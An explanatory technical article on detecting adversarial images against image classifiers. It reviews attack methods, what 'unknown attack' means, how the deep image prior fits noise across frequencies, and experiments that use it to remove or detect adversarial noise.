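# Detecting adversarial images without knowing the attack: blurring networks and the deep image prior

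## Adversarial noise, detectors and what counts as an unknown attack

An adversarial image is a picture altered on purpose so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "panda" or "toaster", gives it the wrong label. The alteration is usually noise too faint for a person to notice. One defense is to add a detector, a second program that rejects incoming pictures that look altered. Detecting a known attack is fairly easy, but defenders don't know in advance which attack will be used. *Real-Time Adversarial Attack Detection with Deep Image Prior* (Richard Evan Sutanto and Sukho Lee, 2020) therefore proposes a detector that learns only from unaltered pictures. It uses a blurring network to start a deep image prior, a network that tends to reproduce a picture's natural structure before its noise. Several other detectors are also said to work without knowledge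 of the attack, but how meaningful that claim is depends on which attacks count as unknown.

### How faint noise changes the answer

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added noise to it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. These figures appear in the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture. The noise was invisible, with a size of 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

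Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. Part of the network may multiply each of the image's n values by a weight and sum the results. If the attacker changes every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007 and every weight of size 0.01, the sum grows by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size, with each sign equally likely to be positive or negative, would typically shift the sum by about 0.03 because most of the changes cancel out.

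Tanay and Griffin dispute this explanation, as *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) reports. They argue that the ordinary signal in the sum also grows with the number of values, so the noise does not become larger relative to it. People who build detectors mostly don't need to settle this disagreement, because on either account the noise has a structure that random noise lacks and that a detector can look for.

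A real network is much more than one sum, so the attacker needs another way to pick the signs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes them from the gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the clean image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss that training minimizes. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how J responds to a small change in each pixel value. The attacker keeps only the gradient's signs and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The difference x′ − x is the adversarial noise. The noise budget ε is the largest change allowed to any value, commonly 8 out of 255 brightness levels. FGSM needs only one gradient calculation, and its noise is very regular because nearly every value moves by exactly ε.

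### The other attacks

The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each one so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within that limit, and is often repeated from many. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of five images and found that the classifier's final loss hardly varied. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Among later variants, MI-FGSM adds momentum to the steps and Auto-PGD adjusts their size as it runs. AutoAttack is a standard suite that combines Auto-PGD with other attacks.

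The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest noise that does the job instead of spending a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where δ is the noise and f falls to zero or below exactly when the classifier outputs the label that the attacker wants. They search for the smallest constant c that still succeeds. An extra setting buys a more confident wrong answer. DeepFool also aims for minimal noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the boundaries between classes as flat, step to the nearest one, and repeat until the label changes. Their noise was on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

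These attacks all spread faint noise over the whole image, so they belong to one attack family, a set of attacks that change images in the same way. But they use different measures of noise size. FGSM, BIM and PGD normally limit the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm), while DeepFool and the usual version of CW keep the overall Euclidean length of the noise (the L2 norm) small.

Some other attacks change a few pixels by a lot, so their natural measure is the number of altered pixels (L0). The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) picks pixels one at a time by their effect on the output. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) showed that altering a single pixel was enough to change the label of 68.36% of test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and of 16.04% in ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

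A patch attack is plainly visible. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene. With the sticker on a table, a classifier classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) warps the image by moving pixels along a smooth flow field without changing their colours, with a penalty when neighbouring pixels move differently. A limit of 8/255 per pixel is not a useful description of either a sticker or a warp.

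Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know. A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker only submits images and sees the outputs, as in the one-pixel attack or the Square Attack, which tries coloured squares at random positions.

### Hardening, cleaning and detecting

Detection is easy to confuse with two other defences. A defender can train a sturdier classifier by including adversarial images, correctly labelled, in its training. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general version as

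$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where L is the classifier's loss, the inner maximum is the worst noise in an allowed set S, and the outer minimum is the training. Any protection this gives is protection against S. It is also expensive: their hardened CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

Noise removal cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. The user gets the right label if the cleaning works, but an attack that survives it still reaches the classifier. Sutanto and Lee cite this risk as the reason to reject suspicious images instead. Cleaning can also damage the image and tends not to remove attacks that change only a few pixels, as Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*.

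A detector only has to decide whether an image is clean or adversarial, and that can be enough. Metzen and colleagues envision a partly autonomous system that hands control to a human and warns that someone may be manipulating it. Detection and cleaning overlap, because one way to detect an attack is to clean the image and check whether the classifier's answer changes. But a method that cleans images well can still be a poor detector, because it will raise frequent false alarms if cleaning also changes the answer on many ordinary images.

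### Thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors output a score, and a higher score usually means a more suspicious image. The threshold is the score at which the verdict switches from clean to adversarial. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that it catches, and Aldahdooh and colleagues count only those that fooled the classifier. Moving the threshold to catch more adversarial images also flags more clean ones.

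A defender who knows nothing about the attack can still set a threshold from clean images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this with a target false positive rate of 2%. The detector in *Learning to Verify* (2026) wrongly rejected between 5.13% and 5.55% of clean test images. A rate near 5% is high when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of those with a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 images, it will flag 90 adversarial ones and 4,995 clean ones, so a person who has to check the flags will soon stop checking them.

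Many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If 5% of clean images score above every adversarial image and the other 95% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.95, but the detector catches nothing at a false positive rate of 1%. AUROC also doesn't show whether anyone could have chosen a workable threshold before seeing the attack.

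### Why training on one attack can miss the next

The obvious way to build a detector is to generate many adversarial images and train a network to tell them from clean ones. Metzen and colleagues did this with a small network that branches off from the classifier's inner layers. The literature, for example *MEAD* (2022), calls such detectors supervised. It calls detectors that learn only from clean images unsupervised, though "clean-trained" is a plainer name.

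A detector trained on clean and adversarial images can learn any feature that separates them. If every adversarial image came from FGSM, it can rely on the uniform step of ε across the picture, which DeepFool's smaller, uneven noise may not contain. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the strength of the training noise also matters. Training on strong noise in effect sets a minimum level of disturbance, below which noise passes as clean. Detectors trained on weak noise still catch strong noise, because it stands out even more.

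Sutanto and Lee go further and write that detectors of this type can catch only the noise in their training. That is too strong, because Metzen and colleagues found that their detector also worked on similar and weaker attacks. Their finding is also slightly at odds with the one-way effect. Still, the conjecture about PGD doesn't imply that a detector trained on PGD will catch all other attacks, because it concerns how far an attack can raise the classifier's loss. Another algorithm can raise the loss no further than PGD does and still leave noise that looks different to a detector.

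Training a detector only on clean images avoids the problem in principle, because the detector learns how ordinary images behave and flags departures, without needing examples of any attack. But it will catch an attack only if the attack disturbs whatever the detector measures, and the training doesn't test whether it does.

Knowledge of attacks can also enter through a detector's design. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) scores an image by its similarity to ten captions such as "An image with noise", using CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space. The method needs only 200 clean images to work out how to combine the ten similarities. As a warning to choose captions carefully, the paper also shows a similar-sounding caption, not among the ten, that separated clean from attacked images poorly.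 Noticing this requires attacked images. "Attack-agnostic" should mean that a detector's builders assumed nothing about which attack would come, and training only on clean images does not guarantee that.

### Four meanings of "unknown attack"

An attack can be unknown to a detector's builders in at least four ways, and each takes a different test.

| What is unknown | Example | What can test it |
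|---|---|---|
| A new strength of a known attack | The builders used FGSM at 8/255; the attacker uses FGSM at 2/255 | Detection tests at several noise budgets, with the threshold held fixed |
| A new algorithm in the same family | The builders used PGD; the attacker uses CW | Tests that train on one algorithm and try another; for clean-trained detectors, a benchmark with several algorithms |
| A new family | The builders had faint noise in mind; the attacker uses a sticker or a warp | Benchmarks or transfer tests that cross from one family to another |
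| An attack designed against the detector | The attacker adjusts the image until it fools classifier and detector together | Attacks made for that particular detector, or a proof |

The number of attacks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how varied they are. FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW and DeepFool are five algorithms from one family. Papers also use "family" and "unseen" differently. *Learning to Verify* treats PGD as a family by itself and counts Auto-PGD, a close variant, among the unseen attacks. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), an "unseen" patch differs from the training patch but belongs to the same family. *NeuroTrace* (2026) is stricter. In one experiment, it trains a single detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them, but rejects the label "attack-agnostic" because none of the test attacks are new.

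Generalising to a new family of attacks is much harder. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argue that real attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to small noise, and they built a set of varied attacks. Existing defences gave little protection against attacks they had not been trained on. Those defences were hardened classifiers, so the result only gives reason to suspect that detectors have the same weakness.

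An attack designed against the detector is a different sort of problem, because here the attacker knows something too. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the detector, and their own comparison of eight detectors assumes zero. With perfect knowledge, the attacker can put the detector into the objective. Metzen and colleagues replace the classifier's cost with

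$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}} + \sigma\,J_{\text{det}}$$

where J_det is high when the detector takes the image for a clean one, and σ sets how much of the effort goes into fooling it. A benchmark of ready-made adversarial images cannot stand in for this, since the attacker has to make the images against the detector in question. Even then, a failed attack shows only that one attack failed. Carlini and Wagner make the general point for classifiers: an attack can put an upper bound on robustness, and a lower bound takes a proof. A proof, in turn, holds for the changes to the image that its assumptions allow, so one about small noise is silent on stickers.

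Measurements of how a network rebuilds an image and experiments that remove noise do not directly test any of the four. They can give a reason to expect detection to carry over. For instance, if a network reproduces natural structure before any faint noise, it should not matter much whether the noise came from PGD or CW. But a detector needs a threshold and will raise some false alarms, and these experiments involve neither.

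## Measurements of how an untrained network rebuilds an image

A deep image prior is an image-generating network that starts with random weights and learns to reproduce a single picture. In image restoration, a prior is an assumption about what pictures normally look like, which a program needs to guess what lies under noise or damage. Programs usually learn their priors from large collections of pictures, but Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) found in *Deep Image Prior* that the structure of a convolutional network provides a good prior before any training. Because of that structure, the network reproduces a picture's natural content sooner than it reproduces random noise. Adversarial noise isn't random, so how soon the network reproduces it has to be measured separately.

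### Fitting a network to one picture

The procedure starts with a block of random numbers z, as tall and wide as the picture and normally 32 layers deep, which stays fixed throughout. A network g with random weights θ turns z into a picture g_θ(z), at first only a smooth blur. An optimiser then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss

$$\|g_\theta(z) - x\|^2$$

where x is the picture to reproduce, whether clean or altered. The loss contains no information about what a clean version of x would look like. Each step yields a new output, so the fit produces a series of pictures. If x is a noisy photograph, the series begins with the blur, passes near the clean photograph and ends at the noisy one. Early stopping means ending the fit while the output is still near the clean photograph.

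Without early stopping, the network eventually reproduces the noise too, because it has about two million weights and a colour picture 128 pixels square has only about 50,000 values. To see how much later this happens, Ulyanov and colleagues tracked the loss for four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The loss fell much faster for the first two. Shuffling keeps every colour in the photograph and destroys only the arrangement, so a photograph must be easy to fit because of how its pixels are arranged.

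They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels to nine standard colour photographs. The usual score for such tests is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by ten decibels when the squared error falls to a tenth. The noisy photographs scored about 20 decibels. After 1,800 steps the network's outputs averaged 29.22, and averaging the outputs over late steps and two runs raised the score to 31.00. CBM3D, a conventional program for removing noise, scored 31.42. The untrained network therefore removes noise about as well as older methods that also need no training pictures.

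### Why structure comes first

A simplified version of the network shows where the order comes from. Suppose the weights move so little during the fit that the output changes in proportion to them:

$$g_\theta(z) \approx g_{\theta_0}(z) + J(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights, and the matrix J, the Jacobian, lists how much each output value changes when each weight changes. Let r_t = x − g_t be the part of the picture that the network has not yet fitted after t steps. One step of gradient descent on half the loss, with step size η, changes the weights by ηJᵀr_t. The output then changes by J times that amount, which leaves

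$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta JJ^\top)\, r_t$$

The matrix JJᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each one is a pattern of pixel values that the matrix merely multiplies by a number λ. Along a pattern w with multiplier λ, the unfitted part therefore shrinks by the same factor at every step:

$$\langle w, r_t \rangle = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, \langle w, r_0 \rangle$$

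If η = 0.5, with λ = 1 for the patterns in the image's structure and λ = 0.01 for those in the noise, then after 10 steps the network has reproduced 99.9% of the structure, because 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, remains unfitted. It has reproduced only 4.9% of the noise, because 0.995¹⁰ is about 0.951. It has reproduced 39% of the noise by step 100 and 99.3% by step 1,000.

In this formula, the share of the noise that the network has fitted doesn't depend on the noise's size or the algorithm that made it. This is the best reason to hope that a detector built on the deep image prior will work against new attacks. But the formula also has no term for whether a pattern is noise, so the network would fit 99.9% of any noise along a pattern with λ = 1 after 10 steps, just as it would the structure.

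*Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (Heckel and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) works out which patterns a small two-layer network fits fastest. The patterns are approximately sine and cosine waves, and λ typically falls quickly as the waves get finer. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Networks tend to fit low frequencies first, which is called spectral bias. Most of a natural photograph's energy lies at low frequencies, while random noise has equal energy at all frequencies.

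Heckel and Soltanolkotabi also proved that if the clean signal uses only the p lowest of n frequencies, early stopping leaves a squared error of at most a constant times p/n of the noise's energy. That is roughly the portion of the noise at the signal's own frequencies, which the method can't separate from the signal. The network fits a picture faster than noise, which they attribute to the fixed smoothing filters that enlarge the picture inside it. A network with learned filters fitted a picture only slightly faster than noise, and this advantage disappeared as they added more weights.

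### How far the simplified account holds

The assumption that the weights barely move is accurate only for very wide networks. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a real network of three layers and 256 channels on a one-dimensional signal, and the two behaved very similarly.

The agreement is much worse for photographs. Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, compared plain gradient descent, which the derivation describes, with Adam, the usual optimiser for the deep image prior, which gives each weight its own step size. Starting from random z, gradient descent was nearly useless for cleaning photographs. It reached only 16.5 decibels with a U-Net, a common network for image processing, and 15.0 with a similar design called an autoencoder.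 Adam reached 28.3 and 29.2 respectively.

Tachella and colleagues attribute the gap to Adam changing the weights of the network's inner layers more. The patterns and their speeds therefore change during the fit and adapt to small patches that recur in the picture. One section of their paper is titled "The DIP is not a low-pass filter". A low-pass filter removes high frequencies indiscriminately, which blurs edges along with noise. *EL-DIP* (2026), which uses a deep image prior to map the stiffness of body tissue, attributes its resistance to noise only partly to spectral bias.

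The starting input also matters. When Tachella and colleagues used the noisy picture as z, gradient descent improved to about 27 decibels with both networks. *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (2026) used a rough first reconstruction of a scan as the input, and the network's patterns came to resemble the true image more closely. Results from a random start may therefore not carry over to Sutanto and Lee's detector, which starts from a blurring network.

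### Measuring the frequencies

*The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) measured how quickly real networks fit known frequencies. The target was a one-dimensional signal made of two waves, one with 5 cycles and one with 50. A ten-layer convolutional network matched the 5-cycle wave after 45 steps and the 50-cycle wave after 151. A network with fully connected layers instead of convolutions, which ignores where a value sits in the signal, matched both waves at the same time.

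Making the network fully connected also made it much worse at removing noise. On nine photographs, the usual network reached 27.47 decibels, while two fully connected versions reached 20.54 and 19.17. Chakrabarty and Maji used the best output from every run, so stopping at the wrong step can't explain the difference.

Width also mattered. A purely convolutional network with 1,280 channels per layer generally matched the fast wave first. This fits Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's finding that learned filters alone don't guarantee that a network fits low frequencies first. Spectral bias therefore shouldn't be assumed in every convolutional network.

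In the test that matters most here, they added smooth, low-frequency noise to two photographs with a lot of fine detail, and the deep image prior failed to remove it. After 20 steps the network had reproduced the noise but not the detail, and after 500 it had reproduced both. None of its outputs came near the clean photographs, so no stopping rule could have helped.

Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021), in *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, measured the order in which an untrained network reproduces the frequencies of ordinary photographs. At each step they divided the strength of every frequency in the output by its strength in the target, then averaged the ratios within each of five bands, from lowest to highest. A ratio near 1 means that the network has reproduced the band. For pictures with random noise, compression damage and missing regions, the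 low bands approached 1 quickly and the high bands lagged behind. Image quality peaked when the lowest band was almost fully reproduced and the highest was not, then fell as the network reproduced more of the high bands.

The network still rebuilt low frequencies before high ones when Shi and colleagues removed either the half that compresses its input or the layers that enlarge the image. But without the enlarging layers, high frequencies appeared sooner and the best output was worse. They also prevented the later decline in quality by limiting how strongly each layer amplifies differences in its input. A limit of 2 worked, a limit of 3 allowed the noise to return, and a limit of 1 lost some of the picture's broad structure. They leave open how to find the best limit for a given picture.

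In *Deep Spectral Prior*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare the output with the target frequency by frequency instead of pixel by pixel, and they say that their method doesn't need early stopping. Their proofs don't support this. One corollary proves that the new loss exactly equals the old one, so the same optimiser with the same start should produce the same series of pictures. Another result has the output converging to the noisy target. The proof that high-frequency noise stays out assumes that training is stopped early or that the noise is slow to arrive, as with the original deep image prior.

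Their experiment on stopping used one photograph of a plane and ran for 3,000 steps. The ordinary deep image prior peaked at around 1,800 steps and then fell to 28.83 decibels, while the new method was still improving at 30.52. If the losses really are equal, something else in the set-up must explain the difference, and the new method might also decline in a longer run. For now it is safer to assume that a deep image prior needs early stopping unless something limits the network, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

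The best step at which to stop also varies from image to image. Alkhouri and colleagues fitted the same network to four photographs of cats, using the same starting weights and noise level, and the best output came at a different step for each photograph.

### What happens to adversarial noise

Kattamis, Adel and Weller (2019), in *Exploring Properties of the Deep Image Prior*, attacked 20 images with the adversarial methods FGSM, BIM and a variant of BIM that pushes the classifier towards the label to which it assigns the lowest probability. The attack strengths ranged from 1 to 100, apparently in brightness levels out of 255. They fitted a deep image prior to each attacked image and, every 100 steps, classified the output with ResNet18, a standard classifier.

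ResNet18's confidence in the true class rose to a peak early in the fit, then fell as the output approached the attacked image. The timing of the peak varied with the attack and its strength. For one attacked picture of a knife, confidence in the true class passed 0.5 after only 200 steps. The output was still very blurry at 300 to 400 steps, but a map of the pixels that mattered most to ResNet18 already showed the knife's main features.

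They then tested the method as a defence on 500 ImageNet images from 200 classes. They chose images that ResNet18 classified correctly, so its accuracy on the clean images is 100% before reconstruction. The table gives the share of images classified correctly without reconstruction and after fits of three different lengths.

| Images and attack strength | No reconstruction | 500 steps | 750 steps | 1,000 steps |
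|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 67.5% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| FGSM, 2 | 21.7% | 66.2% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| FGSM, 5 | 3.5% | 61.2% | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| FGSM, 10 | 2.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| BIM, 10 | 0.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Least-likely-class BIM, 10 | 1.1% | 64.2% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Average of the five attacks | 5.8% | 62.3% | 68.9% | 70.6% |

The recovery from 5.8% to 70.6% is large. Kattamis and colleagues cite an earlier defence that randomly alters the input and reached 65.1%, 54.5% and 52.4% against the three strengths of FGSM. The deep image prior did better on all three at 1,000 steps.

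Most of the remaining errors come from the reconstruction, not the attack. At 1,000 steps the classifier got 20.4% of clean images wrong, and its error rate on attacked images was on average only 9 points higher, compared with about 5 points higher at 500 steps. A longer fit restores detail that the classifier needs, but it also restores some of the noise. For the strongest FGSM attack, the harm from the noise already outweighed the benefit of the detail by 1,000 steps. Kattamis and colleagues didn't try longer fits because they were so slow.

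They didn't build a detector, but their figures suggest how well a simple one would work if it flagged every image whose label changed after 1,000 steps. It would wrongly flag 20.4% of the clean images, since all of them began with the right label. It would catch at least 69% of the BIM images, because the share with the right label rose from 0.2% to 69.2%. The false positive rate is about four times the 5% that already gives a human checker too many false alarms when attacks are rare. It would probably be higher still on images that are harder for ResNet18 to classify. A practical detector needs a better score than a changed label, or a reconstruction that damages the image less.

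All five attacks are FGSM or repeated FGSM, so the results are good evidence for changes in strength and weaker evidence for new algorithms.

Kattamis and colleagues suggest that the early outputs may contain mainly robust features, an explanation that doesn't rely on frequency. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier divided the features that a classifier uses into robust ones, which survive small changes to the image, and non-robust ones, which help to predict the label but mean nothing to people. Adversarial noise exploits the non-robust features. To test their explanation, Kattamis and colleagues fitted networks to two existing sets of CIFAR-10 images, one that emphasised robust features and one that emphasised non-robust features. Confidence in the true class peaked for the robust images and dipped for the non-robust ones, in line with the hypothesis. But they describe the early effect as "very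 subtle", and it would also appear if non-robust features tended to have higher frequencies.

### Whether adversarial noise has high frequencies

The usual explanation for these recoveries depends on an unproven assumption that adversarial noise lies mainly at high frequencies. The network fits high frequencies late, so its early outputs would then leave out the noise. Many researchers made this assumption partly because people can't see the noise and partly because blurring an image often defeats the attack.

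In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) call it a misconception that adversarial noise is high-frequency. They measured how strongly each frequency in PGD noise affected the output of ordinary classifiers. High frequencies mattered most for CIFAR-10, and low to middle frequencies mattered most for ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet. The pattern held for a second classifier design, for resized images and for noise limited by its L2 norm. When they confined attacks to single frequencies, high ones worked best against CIFAR-10 classifiers. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, even low-frequency noise could be invisible to people.

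They also object to the inference from blurring. To show that high frequencies carry the attack, one should also remove the low frequencies and see whether the attack survives. But low frequencies carry much of the information about the correct label, so the classifier would fail whether or not the attack survived.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, avoided part of that objection. They combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean original, and the reverse, so that every test image kept its full range of frequencies. For an ordinary convolutional classifier on CIFAR-10, the middle and high frequencies accounted for most of the attack's effect. When they only filtered the attacked images, accuracy rose to around 40% as they let in more frequencies, then dropped to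 zero. This rise and fall resembles the confidence curves of Kattamis and colleagues, although here a plain filter produced it.

In vision transformers, a newer type of classifier that compares patches across the whole image, the low and middle frequencies of the noise caused much of the damage, by contrast. The same was true of convolutional classifiers hardened by training on adversarial images. An attacker's noise therefore depends on the target classifier as well as the pictures, and *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reached the same conclusion.

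The studies disagree about Tiny ImageNet. Chen and colleagues report that middle and high frequencies matter there for convolutional classifiers, while *A Spectral Perspective* finds classifiers much more vulnerable at low frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues did. The studies use different methods, with some filtering finished noise and others measuring how the classifier responds to each frequency band. Newer measurements in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) support the broader point that ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10. PGD noise against an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than noise against its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

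An attacker can also choose which frequencies to perturb. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD to one frequency band at a time when attacking models that answer questions about images. With a budget of 8/255, the low-frequency version succeeded on 79% of 400 samples and the high-frequency version on 82%. The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) produces its noise through the decoder of an image generator, and the noise is concentrated near frequency zero. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) traces deliberate low-frequency attacks back to 2018.

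The deep image prior reproduced this kind of noise first in Chakrabarty and Maji's failed test. The test used ordinary smooth noise and no classifier, so it doesn't prove that a low-frequency attack would survive reconstruction, but it does remove the main reason to expect that it wouldn't. An attacker could defeat the mechanism just by making the noise smoother, while staying within the same family and noise budget.

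Kattamis and colleagues' success is then a little puzzling, since they used ImageNet, where the damaging frequencies are supposedly low to middle. They may have succeeded because their attacks all keep only the sign of each gradient value. Maiya and colleagues note that this turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content, which the network would fit late. Another possible reason is that Adam adapts the network to repeated patches, so the order in which the network fits content doesn't depend only on frequency.

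Removing only part of the noise may also be enough. In the earlier example of a weighted sum, adversarial noise shifted the result by 10.5 because all the small changes moved it in the same direction. If the network has reproduced only 39% of each change, the shift is about 4.1, which may no longer be enough to change the label. Kattamis and colleagues recorded the classifier's answers but not how much noise remained in each output, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

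The network's delay in fitting faint noise is of little use against attacks outside this family. A sticker has edges and areas of solid colour, so the network will probably reproduce it about as early as the objects around it. A smoothly warped photograph has no added noise for the network to leave out.

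## Experiments that remove adversarial noise with the deep image prior

If a network reproduces a picture before it reproduces the adversarial noise, a defender can fit a network to every incoming picture, stop early, and classify the network's output. Kattamis and colleagues tried this, stopping each fit after a fixed number of steps. Other groups then tested it on more attacks and looked for better ways to decide when to stop. These results also matter for detectors that clean a picture and check whether its label changes.

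### Two small early experiments

Sutanto and Lee tried noise removal before they built their detector. They took 100 cat photographs and attacked Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, with a targeted form of FGSM. The attacker picks a wrong label, y_fool, and moves every pixel value in the direction that makes that label more likely:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{\text{fool}})\big)$$

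The experiments used noise budgets of 0.008 and 0.08, which are about 2 and 20 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Inception-v3 classified about 95% of the clean photographs correctly and 1% of the attacked ones. Cleaning the attacked photographs raised its accuracy on them to as much as 87%.

The network's input was the attacked photograph instead of the usual block of random numbers, so the loss became ‖x′ − g_θ(x′)‖². Tachella and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of input can matter a great deal. Sutanto and Lee compared a cleaned picture with the original and saw differences along the edges but no adversarial pattern.

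Accuracy on the recovered images came within 8 points of the clean accuracy. But every picture showed a cat and the noise always came from FGSM, so the experiment covers only new strengths of a known attack.

*Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* (Gandhi and Jain, 2020) studies classifiers that label faces as real or fake. The fakes are deepfakes, pictures in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. To make fakes pass as real, Gandhi and Jain used two attacks, CW and FGSM with a budget of 0.02 (about 5 levels out of 255). Two classifiers that had caught over 95% of ordinary fakes caught fewer than 27% of the attacked ones, even when the attacker had computed the noise on the other classifier.

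The outputs of a deep image prior are slightly blurry, so Gandhi and Jain first trained one classifier further on a set in which about 40% of the pictures were blurred. They then fitted a network to each of 100 test pictures for 10,000 steps and classified the output at step 6,000. Forty of the pictures were attacked fakes that had fooled the classifier, and 40 were attacked fakes that hadn't. The rest were ten unattacked fakes and ten real faces. At the threshold used for their main result, the classifier caught 38 of the 40 fakes that had fooled it and correctly classified 59 of the other 60 pictures.

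These figures are less impressive than they look. Ninety of the 100 pictures were fakes, so always answering "fake" would have been right 90% of the time. The classifier also seems to lean towards "fake" while an output is still unfinished, since even a real face took some steps to be classified as "real". Stopping early therefore favours "fake", which is the correct answer for every attacked picture in the test.

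Only the ten real faces can show how often this method leads the classifier to mislabel real images as fake. The classifier called one of them fake at the main threshold and three at a stricter threshold that caught every fake. Gandhi and Jain chose step 6,000 after trying steps from 2,500 to 7,500, and they don't mention using a separate set of images to make that choice. They also caution that most classifiers need protection for more than one class.

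### Two priors in a row against a denoiser trained on attacks

Shi, Fan and colleagues (2020) report a larger comparison in *Unsupervised Adversarial Defense through Tandem Deep Image Priors*. Their method uses two untrained networks. The first captures the main content of the attacked picture, and the second rebuilds a clean version from the first one's output.

One of its rivals was HGD, the high-level representation guided denoiser, which learns from many pairs of clean and attacked pictures. HGD's training minimises

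$$\sum_i \|f(x_i) - f(d(x_i'))\|^2$$

where d is the denoiser and f is the output of the classifier. HGD therefore learns to undo the noise's effect on the classifier, even if the pixels don't match exactly. The other rival, ComDefend, passes the picture through a trained compression network. The table gives the share of pictures that Inception-v3 classified correctly.

| Pictures | No defence | HGD | ComDefend | Tandem priors |
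|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.4% | 81.7% | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepFool | 1% | 80.8% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| FGSM | 10.9% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| CW | 0% | 15.3% | 60.7% | 65.2% |
| BIM | 0% | 0.8% | 34% | 47.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 0% | 0.4% | 40.2% | 53.6% |

HGD almost completely undoes DeepFool but is useless against BIM. All five attacks belong to one family, so a defender who had tested HGD only on FGSM and DeepFool would have had no reason to expect it to fail against BIM. The pattern recurs with three other classifiers, where HGD scored at least 70% on DeepFool and below 4% on BIM.

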